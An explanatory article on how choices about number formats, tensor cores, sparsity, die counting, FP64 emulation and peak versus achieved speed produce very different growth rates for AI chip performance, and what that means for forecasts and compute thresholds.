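# How measurement choices shape AI hardware statistics, forecasts and compute rules

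## What a hardware progress statistic contains

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips, which have become faster year after year for about two decades. Researchers, chip makers and officials usually sum up the improvement in one number, either a yearly growth rate or the time that performance takes to double. That number depends a good deal on how they measure the improvement.

At least three growth rates for AI chip performance have been calculated for much the same period. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, puts the growth in AI chip speed at 36% a year. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, find 62% for the datacentre chips of Nvidia, the dominant maker. They also calculate a rate of 138% for "Huang's law", a rule of thumb named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Over eight years, the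 first rate multiplies performance by about 12, the second by 47 and the third by more than 1,000. The rates differ because of how progress was measured, including which other chips were considered alongside Nvidia's, and not because Nvidia's chips themselves differed.

### Operations, speeds and number formats

These chips are AI accelerators, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes as processors specialised for the massively parallel arithmetic that AI needs. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first designed to draw images. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium do the same job but did not develop from graphics chips.

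These chips mostly do arithmetic on floating-point numbers. A floating-point number is a computer's version of scientific notation, with some digits and an exponent that places the point. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. Higham (2023), a numerical analyst, also counts a square root as one. Multiplying two lists of n numbers pairwise and summing the products takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, or 2n − 1 FLOP. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices repeats this n² times, which takes about 2n³ FLOP when n is large. Most of a neural network's computation is matrix multiplication, so anyone who knows the network's dimensions can estimate the arithmetic it needs.

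FLOP is a unit for counting floating-point operations, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. The common abbreviations "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" blur this distinction, so the forum post *Avoid the abbreviation “FLOPs”* recommends "FLOP" and "FLOP/s" instead. Higham found that dictionaries disagree too, with Chambers defining a flop as an operation and the Oxford English Dictionary defining it as an operation per second. A petaflop/s-day is a count of operations, despite the "/s" in its name. It equals 10^15 operations per second sustained for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

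Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is also a count, but some professional publications wrongly describe it as a rate. *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, defines it as a cumulative number of operations "per second", and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes regulatory thresholds the same way. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) correctly define it as a cumulative amount, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

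The two readings imply very different amounts of hardware. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in a 16-bit format. Ten thousand H100s would perform 10^25 FLOP in about twelve days at top speed, or in a month at a more realistic 40% of top speed. Reaching a speed of 10^25 FLOP/s would take ten billion H100s, while the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips of all kinds by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

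A number format sets how many bits (0s or 1s) represent each number and what each bit stands for. FP32 is a floating-point format with 32 bits, and FP16 is one with 16. INT8 stores whole numbers in 8 bits, so its calculations are strictly operations rather than FLOP. According to the documentation of Epoch AI's chip database, more bits give more precision but require more storage and more work per calculation. AI models work surprisingly well at low precision, so designers have kept adding shorter formats.

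A chip's speed therefore depends on the number format and on which of its units does the calculation. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), the H100 reaches about 15 times its ordinary FP32 speed in FP16, and about 30 times in INT8. Shorter numbers account for only part of the difference, because the faster figures also come from tensor cores, units that multiply small matrices in one step, while the FP32 figure comes from general-purpose units.

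### The parts of the statistic

Every hardware progress figure has a numerator, usually a speed in some number format. This may be the peak, which is the theoretical maximum on the maker's data sheet, or the speed a real program achieved. Nearly all published trends use the peak, because old chips have data sheets but mostly lack comparable test results. The numerator can also measure something other than arithmetic, such as memory speed. Higham points out that moving data can take as much time as the calculations, or more. In Epoch AI's 2023 study, the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory doubled about every 4 years, compared with 2.3 years for arithmetic speed.

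Many figures also have a denominator, either dollars or watts, and growth in the denominator lowers the figure's growth rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that release prices of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs rose by about 15% a year, so 62% annual growth in speed becomes 41% annual growth in speed per dollar (1.62 / 1.15 = 1.41).

A per-dollar figure can draw attention away from how the computation was measured. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips reports that Nvidia's H100, from 2022, cost six times as much as its P100, from 2016, but does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. The overview gives no number format with that figure. In Epoch AI's own table of chip speeds, the H100 is about 52 times as fast as the P100 when both use 16 bits, which works out to about nine times as much computation per dollar. The result is seventeen if the H100 uses a format half as wide as the P100's. That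 may fairly describe how buyers used the two chips, but it is not a comparison at the same number format.

A hardware progress statistic also depends on which chips it includes and how it weights them. Epoch AI's database now holds over 180 accelerators from many makers, and it includes a GPU or TPU if someone used it to train a notable model or if a major cloud company rents it out for AI work. Del Sozzo and colleagues use 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs. When they fit a trend to all of them, each model counts once, so an obscure variant has the same weight as a chip that sold in the millions. Other statistics weight chips by spending or sales volume. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard tracks what the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts sales of each chip into "H100-equivalents" by dividing the chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and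 multiplying by the number of units sold.

A hardware progress statistic also needs a clear definition of one item. NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) records Huang presenting "40 million times more compute in just ten years" in a March 2026 keynote. He was comparing the DGX-1 of 2016, a single computer with eight GPUs and 170 trillion FLOP/s, with a platform made up of several kinds of rack-sized machine. One of those racks, with 72 GPUs, is quoted at 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about 21,000 times the DGX-1. The gain per GPU is about 2,350 times, and even that is probably inflated by the newer chip's use of a shorter number format. Most of the 40 million comes from comparing one computer with something close to a whole datacentre.

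The last part is the time window. Epoch AI's dashboard shows performance per dollar growing 49% a year since 2023, but the growth was uneven. There was almost none until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The group's overview gives a doubling every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% a year. There is little reason to expect a rate from three uneven years to match one from fifteen, but the window doesn't explain the whole gap because the two figures also weight chips differently.

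### From a list of chips to a growth rate

The standard method assumes that performance grows by a constant percentage each year, and then finds the percentage that fits best.

1. For each chip, write down the release date t, in years, and the performance P.
2. Take the natural logarithm of P. Equal percentage gains become equal steps, so steady exponential growth turns into a straight line.
3. Fit the line ln P = a + bt by least squares, which means choosing a and b so that the squared vertical gaps between the chips and the line add up to as little as possible. The intercept a sets the height of the line and the slope b its steepness.
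4. Convert the slope. Each year multiplies performance by e^b, so annual growth is e^b − 1. The doubling time T satisfies e^(bT) = 2, which gives T = ln 2 / b.

For the 36% annual growth rate, e^b = 1.36, so b = ln 1.36 ≈ 0.307 and the doubling time is T = 0.693 / 0.307 ≈ 2.25 years, which Epoch AI reports as 2.3. (Dividing 100 by 36 gives 2.8 years, which is wrong because it ignores compounding.) Some sources express the same slope in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, per year, which is b divided by ln 10.

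| Growth per year | Slope b | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Multiple after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 0.307 | 2.3 years | 0.13 | 12 |
| 62% | 0.482 | 1.4 years | 0.21 | 47 |
| 138% | 0.867 | 0.8 years | 0.38 | 1,030 |

The 138% annual growth rate in Huang's law is calculated from two chips rather than a line fitted to many. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Unfolds GPU, Interconnect Roadmaps Out To 2027* (2024) describes the Nvidia chart behind it, on which performance rises by a factor of 1,053 between a 2016 chip and a 2024 chip. The eighth root of 1,053 is about 2.39, which matches the 138% to within rounding. Anything unusual about either chip directly affects this rate. Fitting a line to more chips reduces that effect but doesn't remove it.

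Published trends often come with an error range, which shows how much the estimate would vary with a somewhat different sample of chips under the same rules. Epoch AI's 2023 study estimates that the FP32 speed of AI chips doubles every 2.3 years, with a range of 2.1 to 2.6 years, or growth of 31% to 39% a year. The study calculates this range by repeatedly resampling the chips and refitting the line. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate their 90% ranges from the scatter of chips around the line. Neither kind of range accounts for the effect of changing the rules, which can produce growth rates far outside Epoch AI's range, such as 62% or 138% a year.

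### Level errors and rate errors

Measurement choices can introduce two kinds of error. A level error multiplies every chip's performance by the same factor k. Since ln(kP) = ln k + ln P, it shifts the whole line by ln k but leaves the slope b, and therefore the growth rate, unchanged. A rate error changes the slope because the factor differs between early and late chips.

The definition of a FLOP, for example, has changed. Higham recounts that in the late 1970s the numerical analysts Cleve Moler and Charles Van Loan used "flop" for a multiplication together with the addition that follows it. A standard textbook switched in 1989 to the present definition, which counts the same step as two FLOPs. Applying the old definition to every AI chip would halve all the speeds and leave the growth rate at 36% a year. But suppose an analyst joins a table of early chips that uses the old definition to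 a table of later chips that uses the new one. Over an eight-year series, the extra factor of two raises the growth rate calculated from the first and last chips from 36% to 48% a year. A least-squares line through chips spread evenly over those years gives about 55% if the definition switches at the midpoint.

Datasets can differ in level but have nearly the same growth rate. Epoch AI's 2023 study compared chips common in AI research with a much larger collection of general GPUs, and found the AI chips faster throughout but the two growth rates nearly identical. Chip data are therefore needed to tell whether a particular measurement choice produces a level error or a rate error. For example, if programs reach only 40% of peak speed on old and new chips alike, counting peak speed produces only a level error. If that share changes over the years, the growth rate is wrong too.

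An error in a projection's starting level stays the same size over time, while an error in its growth rate compounds. If speed grows 36% a year, a starting speed that is twice the true value puts every future milestone one doubling time, or about 2.3 years, too early. Two projections that start from the same chip but grow at 36% and 62% a year differ by a factor of 2.4 after five years and 5.8 after ten.

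Forecasters depend mainly on the rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extends observed trends to 2030 and projects a leading machine with 2 × 10^22 16-bit FLOP/s, two million chips and a hardware cost of $200 billion. That is 10^16 FLOP/s per chip, four times the speed of Nvidia's best chip of 2025. The forecast therefore assumes that chips get roughly 32% faster each year. At one of the faster published rates, the same machine would need far fewer chips.

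Legal thresholds depend on a statistic's level. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to carry systemic risk under the EU's AI Act. US export controls set a similar threshold for the speed of a single chip. Counting operations in a way that doubles or halves every figure doesn't change the growth rate, but it can move a model or chip across a threshold.

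## What counts as one operation

A chip's peak speed equals the number of its arithmetic units, times the operations each unit performs per clock cycle, times the number of cycles per second. The number of operations per cycle depends on a counting convention. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that each general-purpose unit in Nvidia's chips (a "CUDA core") is a multiply-accumulate unit, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total in a single cycle. Since 2010, one instruction, the fused multiply-add, has covered both steps and rounded the result only once, but chip makers still count it as two operations.

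The main version of the H100 has 16,896 CUDA cores for FP32 arithmetic and runs at up to about 1.98 billion cycles per second. Each core can complete one fused multiply-add per cycle. The data sheet's figure of 67 TFLOP/s (one TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s) counts that instruction as two operations. Counting it as one would give about 33 TFLOP/s.

Counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations is more convenient because it matches how people usually count the work. The usual figure of 2n³ FLOP for multiplying two n × n matrices counts multiplications and additions separately, so dividing it by the chip's speed in FLOP/s gives a time. Someone who counts a model's work in multiply-accumulates but takes the chip's speed in FLOP/s will get half the correct time.

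### Number formats and why shorter ones are faster

An integer format spaces its values evenly. INT8, for example, covers the whole numbers from −128 to 127. A floating-point format uses some of its bits for an exponent, so its values are close together near zero and far apart at the top of the range. One bit holds the sign, and the rest hold the fraction, which determines how many significant digits a number has.

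| Format | Bits | Sign / exponent / fraction | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 1 / 11 / 52 | 1.8 × 10^308 |
| FP32 | 32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| TF32 | 19 | 1 / 8 / 10 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| BF16 | 16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| FP16 | 16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 65,504 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 1 / 4 / 3 | 448 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 4 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 6 |

FP4 can represent only 15 values: zero and plus or minus 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. It is usable because small groups of numbers share a scale factor. Nvidia's version stores an 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average.

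Format names can mislead. Nvidia's TF32, for example, is a 19-bit format, which the company presents as a substitute for FP32 in AI work. The H100 reaches 67 TFLOP/s in true FP32 and 495 in TF32. Epoch AI lists the two formats separately, while Del Sozzo and colleagues treat both as FP32, so the two datasets' figures for the H100's "32-bit performance" differ sevenfold.

Chips process shorter numbers faster partly because shorter numbers need much smaller multipliers. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so halving the number of digits cuts the work to a quarter. FP32 has 24 significant bits (23 stored and an implied leading 1) and FP16 has 11, so an FP32 multiplier should need about (24/11)², or 4.8, times the area. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, reports that on an older manufacturing process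 an FP32 multiplier takes 7,700 square micrometres and an FP16 multiplier 1,640, a ratio of 4.7. Integer arithmetic needs even less area, especially for addition, because a floating-point adder must first line up the two exponents. A 16-bit floating-point adder is about 20 times as large as a 16-bit integer adder.

Halving the bit width usually doubles a chip's speed, although it could quadruple it if arithmetic were the only constraint. The most likely reason is that the arithmetic units also need a supply of numbers. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from a small memory on the chip takes 5 picojoules, more than the 3.7 that an FP32 multiplication takes, and reading it from the main memory takes 640. A data path of fixed width carries twice as many numbers when each is half as long, so speed doubles if designers leave the data paths unchanged. The H100's tensor cores fit this pattern,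 with 495 TFLOP/s in TF32 (which occupies 32 bits in memory), 990 in FP16 and 1,980 in FP8. US export controls score a chip by multiplying its speed by the bit width, so a chip whose speed doubles each time the width halves gets the same score in every format.

Halving the number of bits does not always double a chip's speed, because designers can favor some formats over others. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Nvidia's B300, from 2025, reaches 14,000 TFLOP/s in FP4, 3.1 times its 4,500 in FP8. They also find that going from FP32 to FP64 cuts speed by a factor of 16 or more, because AI rarely needs FP64 and Nvidia devotes little of the chip to it.

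Two formats of equal width can also differ in speed. The H100 is equally fast in INT8 and FP8. But *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at Nvidia's competitor AMD, lists 330 trillion INT8 operations per second for the B300, against 4,500 trillion for the previous year's B200. A chart of "8-bit performance" would show a fourteenfold drop from the B200 to the B300 if it used INT8, and no change if it used dense FP8.

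### Tensor cores

A general-purpose unit uses far more energy fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its operands than doing the arithmetic. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules per instruction, compared with 1.5 for an FP16 multiply-add. Tensor cores spread the overhead over many operations. The first ones, in Nvidia's V100 of 2017, each multiplied two 4-by-4 FP16 matrices and added a third in every cycle. Each of the 16 entries in the result needs four multiply-accumulates, for a total of 64 multiply-accumulates, or 128 FLOP. With such instructions, the overhead falls to about a fifth of the arithmetic energy.

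In 2023, Epoch AI estimated that chips of the time ran roughly ten times as fast with FP16 on tensor cores as with ordinary FP32. The average in its data was about 8. Epoch AI's later table of chip speeds lets readers separate the effect of the shorter format from that of the tensor cores for three generations of Nvidia chips.

| Chip | FP32, ordinary units (TFLOP/s) | FP16, ordinary units | FP16, tensor cores | Gain from shorter format | Gain from tensor cores |
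|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 16 | 31 | 120 | 2× | 4× |
| A100 (2020) | 19 | 78 | 310 | 4× | 4× |
| H100 (2022) | 67 | 130 | 990 | 2× | 8× |

Trend estimates treat this jump differently. Epoch AI fits separate trends for ordinary units and tensor cores, and its estimate of 36% a year for FP16 is meant to describe ordinary units, with the gains from tensor cores on top. Del Sozzo and colleagues fit one trend, using the tensor-core speed for every chip that has tensor cores and the ordinary speed for older chips. They argue that the two kinds of unit compete for space on the chip, so only the combined series shows what the whole chip can do. That is a good reason to combine them when describing the past, but the combined trend is steeper because it includes the one-time gain from the introduction of tensor cores.

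A rough calculation suggests that the step could account for most of the gap between 36% a year and the 62% that Del Sozzo and colleagues find. Their FP16 series uses FP32 speeds for chips before 2016, which had no FP16 hardware, so the change of format and tensor cores together raise the series about eightfold by 2017. If chips are spread evenly from 2007 to 2025, an eightfold step in 2017 adds about 0.17 to the slope b. Subtracting that from 0.482 leaves 0.31, or about 37% a year. The close match is partly luck, since the two studies also include different chips.

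Epoch AI's data doesn't fully separate ordinary speeds from tensor-core speeds either. Its table lists the H100 at 130 TFLOP/s for ordinary FP16 and the B200 at 2,200, but 2,200 is also the B200's tensor-core speed. A trend line fitted to that column therefore includes some of the tensor-core gain it is supposed to exclude. When Epoch AI first announced its hardware database, it put the growth in raw operations per second at only about 20% a year, with further gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats.

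### Sparsity

Since 2020, Nvidia's tensor cores have also been able to skip some multiplications by zero. The feature requires "2:4 sparsity", meaning that at least two values in each group of four neighbours are zero. The chip stores the other two values and their positions and does only half of the multiplications, so the matrix product can take as little as half the time. The speed quoted on data sheets is the full number of operations, including the half that the chip skipped, divided by this shorter time, which doubles the figure.

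A developer must also set half of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to zero in exactly this pattern, and the model must still work well afterwards. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, writes that "no one uses" the feature and treats the H100's dense 989 TFLOP/s in FP16 as its real speed, rather than the 1,979 that Nvidia advertises. But Del Sozzo and colleagues say that sparsity helps in certain AI applications.

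Only chips from 2020 onwards have the feature, so including it changes the growth rate as well as the level. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, doing so raises FP16 growth from 62% to 73% a year and FP32 growth from 51% to 61%.

Specialists can mix up dense and sparse figures. Świrydowicz and colleagues take 10,000 TFLOP/s as the B300's peak in FP8, which is about twice the dense peak of 4,500 and so probably includes sparsity. They use it to calculate that one technique could in theory run up to 641 times as fast as the chip's FP64 hardware, but the dense figure would give 288 times.

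### Huang's law, step by step

Huang's law combines all of these choices. IoT World Today reported that Huang, in his 2024 keynote, described a thousandfold increase in AI compute in eight years, from 19 TFLOP/s on the Pascal generation of 2016 to 20,000 on Blackwell. The first figure is the P100's speed in FP16, and the second is the B200's in FP4 with sparsity. The rate of 138% a year comes from their ratio, 1,053.

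| How the 2024 chip is measured | Speed (TFLOP/s) | Multiple of the P100 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 with sparsity, as presented | 20,000 | 1,053 | 138% |
| Dense FP4 | 10,000 | 526 | 119% |
| Dense, adjusted to 16 bits | 2,500 | 132 | 84% |
| The same, for one of its two dies | 1,250 | 66 | 69% |

Removing sparsity divides the B200's speed by 2. Going from 4 bits back to 16 doubles the width twice, which by the usual rule divides the speed by another 4. The result is 2,500 TFLOP/s, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's table for the version of the chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems. The table lists the plain B200 at 2,200 TFLOP/s and the fastest P100 at 21 rather than 19. With those two figures, the gain is 105-fold, or 79% a year.

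The Next Platform made part of this correction at the time, dividing by 4 for the shorter format but not adjusting for sparsity. It arrived at a 263-fold gain, or 101% a year.

The last row of the table is more debatable because the B200 consists of two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package, while the P100 had one. Someone studying chip manufacturing would want performance per die, but a buyer gets the whole package, which Del Sozzo and colleagues treat as a single GPU. Nvidia itself has wavered between the two counts. SemiAnalysis reported that the company would count each die as a GPU starting with the Rubin generation, which would have doubled the number of GPUs in a rack and halved the speed of each. Nvidia now sells that rack as the Vera Rubin NVL72, named for its 72 packages.

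Even the 69% annual growth rate includes the gain from adding tensor cores, which the P100 lacked. Throughput per package rose twentyfold from the V100's 125 TFLOP/s on tensor cores in 2017 to 2,500 TFLOP/s in 2024. That is 53% a year per package, or 39% per die. Both rates are based on only two chips.

Nvidia has been open about where the gains came from. Dally's 2023 talk compared a different pair of chips, the K20X of 2012 and the H100, and divided a thousandfold gain over ten years into four factors: 16-fold from number formats, 12.5-fold from complex instructions such as those of tensor cores, 2.5-fold from better manufacturing (less than 10% a year) and 2-fold from sparsity. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, also calls the gain from number formats the largest. According to a summary of a lecture in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally has since updated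 the total to 5,000-fold over 12 years and added multi-die packaging to the list of causes.

Dally credits the move from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers with a factor of 16, while the doubling rule would give it a factor of 4. Dividing by 4 shows how fast the finished chip runs if its user goes back to the longer format. The factor of 16 is closer to the saving in circuit area, and so to how much slower the chip would be if designers had never had the shorter format to build around. Dividing the B200's speed by 4 is therefore a modest correction.

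### Whether a trend should switch formats

Del Sozzo and colleagues object to joining FP16, FP8 and FP4 speeds into one series. They reason that a growth rate is useful for prediction only if whatever caused the past growth can happen again, and that number formats can't keep getting shorter. Forecasts should therefore exclude the part of Huang's law that came from shorter formats.

The second premise is hard to dispute. Going from 16 bits to 4 in eight years contributed a factor of 4, or 19% a year. Another eight years at that pace would reach 1-bit numbers, the shortest possible, and loss of accuracy will probably end the trend sooner. Sparsity and the second die each contributed 9% a year. More dies or a sparser pattern could repeat those gains for a while, but more dies also cost more and use more power.

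The first premise also applies to the 62% that Del Sozzo and colleagues report, because that figure includes one-time gains from tensor cores and from a change of format. Their series uses FP32 speeds before 2016, which they defend by pointing out that the older chips had to run 16-bit work at FP32 speed. The same defence works for Huang's chart, since a P100 has no 4-bit hardware and would have to run 4-bit work at FP16 speed. The difference is one of degree, as their series changes format once in 18 years, while Huang's goes from 16 bits to 4 in eight years.

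Buyers gain speed when their work moves to shorter number formats. If a company ran a model in FP16 in 2016 and can run a comparable one in FP4 today with equally good results, its chips now do that job about 500 times as fast. The Next Platform judged that the shorter formats do little harm to language models. A company that has moved only to dense FP8 has gained about 263-fold, and one that still needs 16 bits has gained 132-fold. So a series that changes formats can be a fair record of the past if it follows the formats people used in each year. Huang's chart uses the shortest format each chip supports, whether or not people had moved their work to it. It's better to forecast speed at a fixed format and then add a separate, limited allowance for shorter ones.

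### FP64 results from 8-bit arithmetic

All of this assumes that a speed quoted for a format comes from hardware that works in that format, which is no longer certain for FP64. Scientific simulations have traditionally used FP64, but AI doesn't need it, and the B300's hardware runs FP64 at only 1.3 TFLOP/s, compared with 40 for the B200. Nvidia's alternative is emulation, in which software breaks an FP64 matrix multiplication into many low-precision ones, runs those on tensor cores and combines the results.

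As Świrydowicz and colleagues recount, Ozaki, Ogita, Oishi and Rump published the original scheme in 2012, before tensor cores existed. Mukunoki and colleagues adapted it to FP16 tensor cores in 2020, and Ootomo, Ozaki and Yokota adapted it to INT8 units in 2024. Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura introduced a different method, Ozaki scheme II, in 2025.

Ozaki's original scheme works like long multiplication. Someone who can only multiply single digits can find 47 × 86 by splitting the numbers into 40 + 7 and 80 + 6, multiplying each part of one by each part of the other, and adding 3,200, 240, 560 and 42 to get 4,042. The scheme splits each matrix into "slices" that are short enough for the tensor core to multiply. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits and an INT8 slice holds about 7, so full accuracy takes seven or eight slices. Multiplying every slice of one matrix by every slice of the other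 takes up to 64 matrix multiplications, though the software can drop those too small to affect the result.

Scheme II uses remainders instead. For example, the product 7 × 8 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 9 and 1 when divided by 11, and both remainders can be calculated using only small numbers. The only whole number below 99 with that pair of remainders is 56. For matrices, the software scales both to whole numbers and chooses about 16 divisors, each small enough that the remainders fit in 8 bits. It then does one matrix multiplication per divisor, so about 16 in place of up to 64, and reconstructs the full result from the remainders.

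Świrydowicz and colleagues timed scheme II on three chips. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns they measured these speeds:

| Chip | FP64 hardware (TFLOP/s) | Emulation on INT8 units, 16 divisors | Emulation on FP8 units, 12 divisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD MI355X | 69 | 124 | not tested |
| Nvidia B200 | 36 | 131 | 64 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 1.1 | 8.9 | 64 |

The emulated speeds count the 2n³ FP64 operations that the task would take on ordinary hardware, not the operations the chip performs. To deliver 131 TFLOP/s of FP64 results, the B200 performs about 16 times as many INT8 operations, or 2,100 trillion a second. Sparse figures also measure the task completed rather than the arithmetic performed, but they overstate the arithmetic because they include operations the chip skips.

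In 2026, Nvidia and AMD began to dispute whether such figures count as FP64 speed. According to TechBriefly (2026), Nvidia's new Rubin chip has 33 TFLOP/s of FP64 hardware speed and reaches up to 200 TFLOP/s for matrix multiplication with emulation. TechBriefly also reports that AMD has reservations about how well emulation works in real applications. AMD (2026) projects more than 200 TFLOP/s of hardware FP64 for its upcoming MI430X and advertises this as over six times Rubin's speed. With emulation included, the two chips are about equal at matrix multiplication.

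Part of the disagreement is about accuracy. Nvidia's case relies on work such as *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Anders, Brower and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports results indistinguishable from ordinary FP64 on Nvidia chips and, in favourable cases, a 2.3-fold speed-up on the GB200. Świrydowicz and colleagues also found close agreement in their basic tests. Emulation did better in one respect, giving identical results on all three chips when the FP64 hardware did not.

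They then designed a test to break the emulation. They multiplied the columns of one matrix by various powers of two and divided the matching rows of the other by the same powers, which leaves the true product unchanged. FP64 hardware gave the same answer as before. The emulated results lost accuracy as the range of factors widened, and their overall size was visibly wrong once the factors ranged from about 2^−34 to 2^34. However, the test used an open-source program from the Japanese institute RIKEN, with a fixed number of divisors, rather than Nvidia's own library. Bayraktar (2025), presenting Nvidia's version, described safeguards that switch back to FP64 hardware when emulation can't guarantee a correct result. This protects accuracy, but the fallback would be very slow on a chip with 1.3 TFLOP/s of FP64 hardware.

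It is harder to establish how much scientific work consists of large matrix multiplications. *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (Kampman, 2026) reports AMD's position that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific workloads and can triple memory use. The evidence comes from Świrydowicz and colleagues, who profiled eleven applications and benchmarks and found that ten do not spend most of their effort on FP64 matrix multiplication. For small matrices, with 1,024 rows and columns, emulation ran at about 0.3 times the B200's normal speed. For the largest matrices, it raised memory use from 37.5 to about 120 gigabytes.

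NVIDIA (2026) considers different programs, and writes that many simulations in chemistry and materials science spend most of their time on this kind of multiplication. Both companies may be right about the programs they chose. AMD's eleven include fluid dynamics, heat conduction and neutron transport, but no quantum chemistry. *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026), which appears independent, supports AMD in one case. It found that emulation gave no net benefit on the GB200 for the matrix shapes and accuracy of one simulation method, but does not claim that this holds more widely.

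*FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) proposes changing the programs instead, by rewriting other kinds of calculation, such as updating each point of a grid from its neighbours, as matrix multiplications that tensor cores can emulate. The hardware requirements are also falling. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (2025) replaces the few FP64 steps left in Ozaki's scheme with integer arithmetic, so a chip with no FP64 hardware could produce FP64 results. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) produces them on 4-bit units, about as fast as an existing FP8 version.

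Nvidia is still developing FP64 hardware. *Nvidia Vera Rubin delivers supercomputers for science* (Davison, 2026) reports that the company promoted native FP64 performance when it announced Rubin systems for science in June 2026. According to *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre de plus de 50 000 cœurs* (Guyot, 2026), it unveiled a separate Rubin chip for scientific simulation in November, due in 2028.

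For a statistic, it is sensible to use emulated speed for FP64 matrix multiplication, where emulation is accurate enough, and hardware speed for everything else. The choice has a large effect on the trend. The H100, released in 2022, has an FP64 speed of 34 TFLOP/s on its ordinary units and 67 on its tensor cores. In the four years from the H100 to Rubin, general FP64 speed has not grown. FP64 matrix multiplication has become three times as fast (31% growth a year) if emulation counts, and half as fast if it does not.

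## Peak speed and the speed that programs reach

A data-sheet speed, in any number format, assumes that every arithmetic unit on the chip is busy in every clock cycle. Real programs run well below this peak. Large training runs typically reach about 40% of an H100's peak 16-bit speed, and a language model answering a single user can fall below 1%.

### Boost clocks

The H100 has 528 tensor cores, each of which can complete 512 FP16 multiply-accumulates, or 1,024 FLOP, per cycle. At 1.83 billion cycles per second (1.83 GHz), that comes to 989 TFLOP/s. For the 2017 V100, the same calculation gives 640 tensor cores × 128 FLOP per cycle × 1.53 GHz, or 125 TFLOP/s.

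The chip's design fixes the first two factors, but the clock rate changes while the chip runs. Data sheets use the "boost clock", which the chip reaches when it has power and cooling to spare. Large matrix multiplications keep nearly all the tensor cores switching at once, so the chip soon hits its power limit (700 watts for the H100) and slows its clock to stay within it. Nvidia's figures seem to allow for some of this slowdown. The H100's FP32 peak of 67 TFLOP/s implies a clock of 1.98 GHz, and at that rate the tensor cores would reach 1,070 TFLOP/s rather than the 989 that Nvidia lists.

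In *Strangely, Matrix Multiplications on GPUs Run Faster When Given "Predictable" Data!* (2024), the engineer Horace He showed that a GPU's power limit can reduce its speed. A GPU multiplied matrices full of zeros faster than matrices of random numbers, although the number of operations was the same. Fewer transistors switch when the inputs are zeros, so the chip draws less power and can sustain a higher clock speed.

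Chips differ in how much of their peak speed they reach. In *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark* (2024), SemiAnalysis timed plain 16-bit matrix multiplications, the easiest work for a tensor core. The H100 reached about 720 of its 989 TFLOP/s, or 73%. AMD's MI300X reached about 620 of 1,307, or 47%, and SemiAnalysis blamed much of the shortfall on AMD's software. The MI300X was therefore 14% slower than the H100 in this test, despite having a 32% higher peak.

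### Model and hardware utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak performance that a real workload achieves. For training, the usual version is model FLOP utilisation (MFU), which Chowdhery and colleagues at Google introduced in *PaLM* (2022). It counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. For a language model, that is about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Two of the six come from running the model forward, with one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and four from working out how to adjust the parameters. So for a model with N parameters:

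MFU = (tokens per second × 6N) / (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Training Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model takes about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP per token. Each H100 in the main training run processed roughly 165 tokens per second, so it ran at 400 TFLOP/s, about 41% of its peak speed.

Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) also counts operations that the chips repeat. Training produces more intermediate results than the memory can comfortably hold, so developers often discard some and recalculate them later. Recalculating all of them means running the model forward a second time, which raises the total from 6N to 8N operations per token and makes HFU a third higher than MFU. Google's PaLM model had an MFU of 46.2% and an HFU of 57.8%. HFU measures how busy the chips are, but a developer can keep it high by repeating work, so MFU is the better measure of useful speed.

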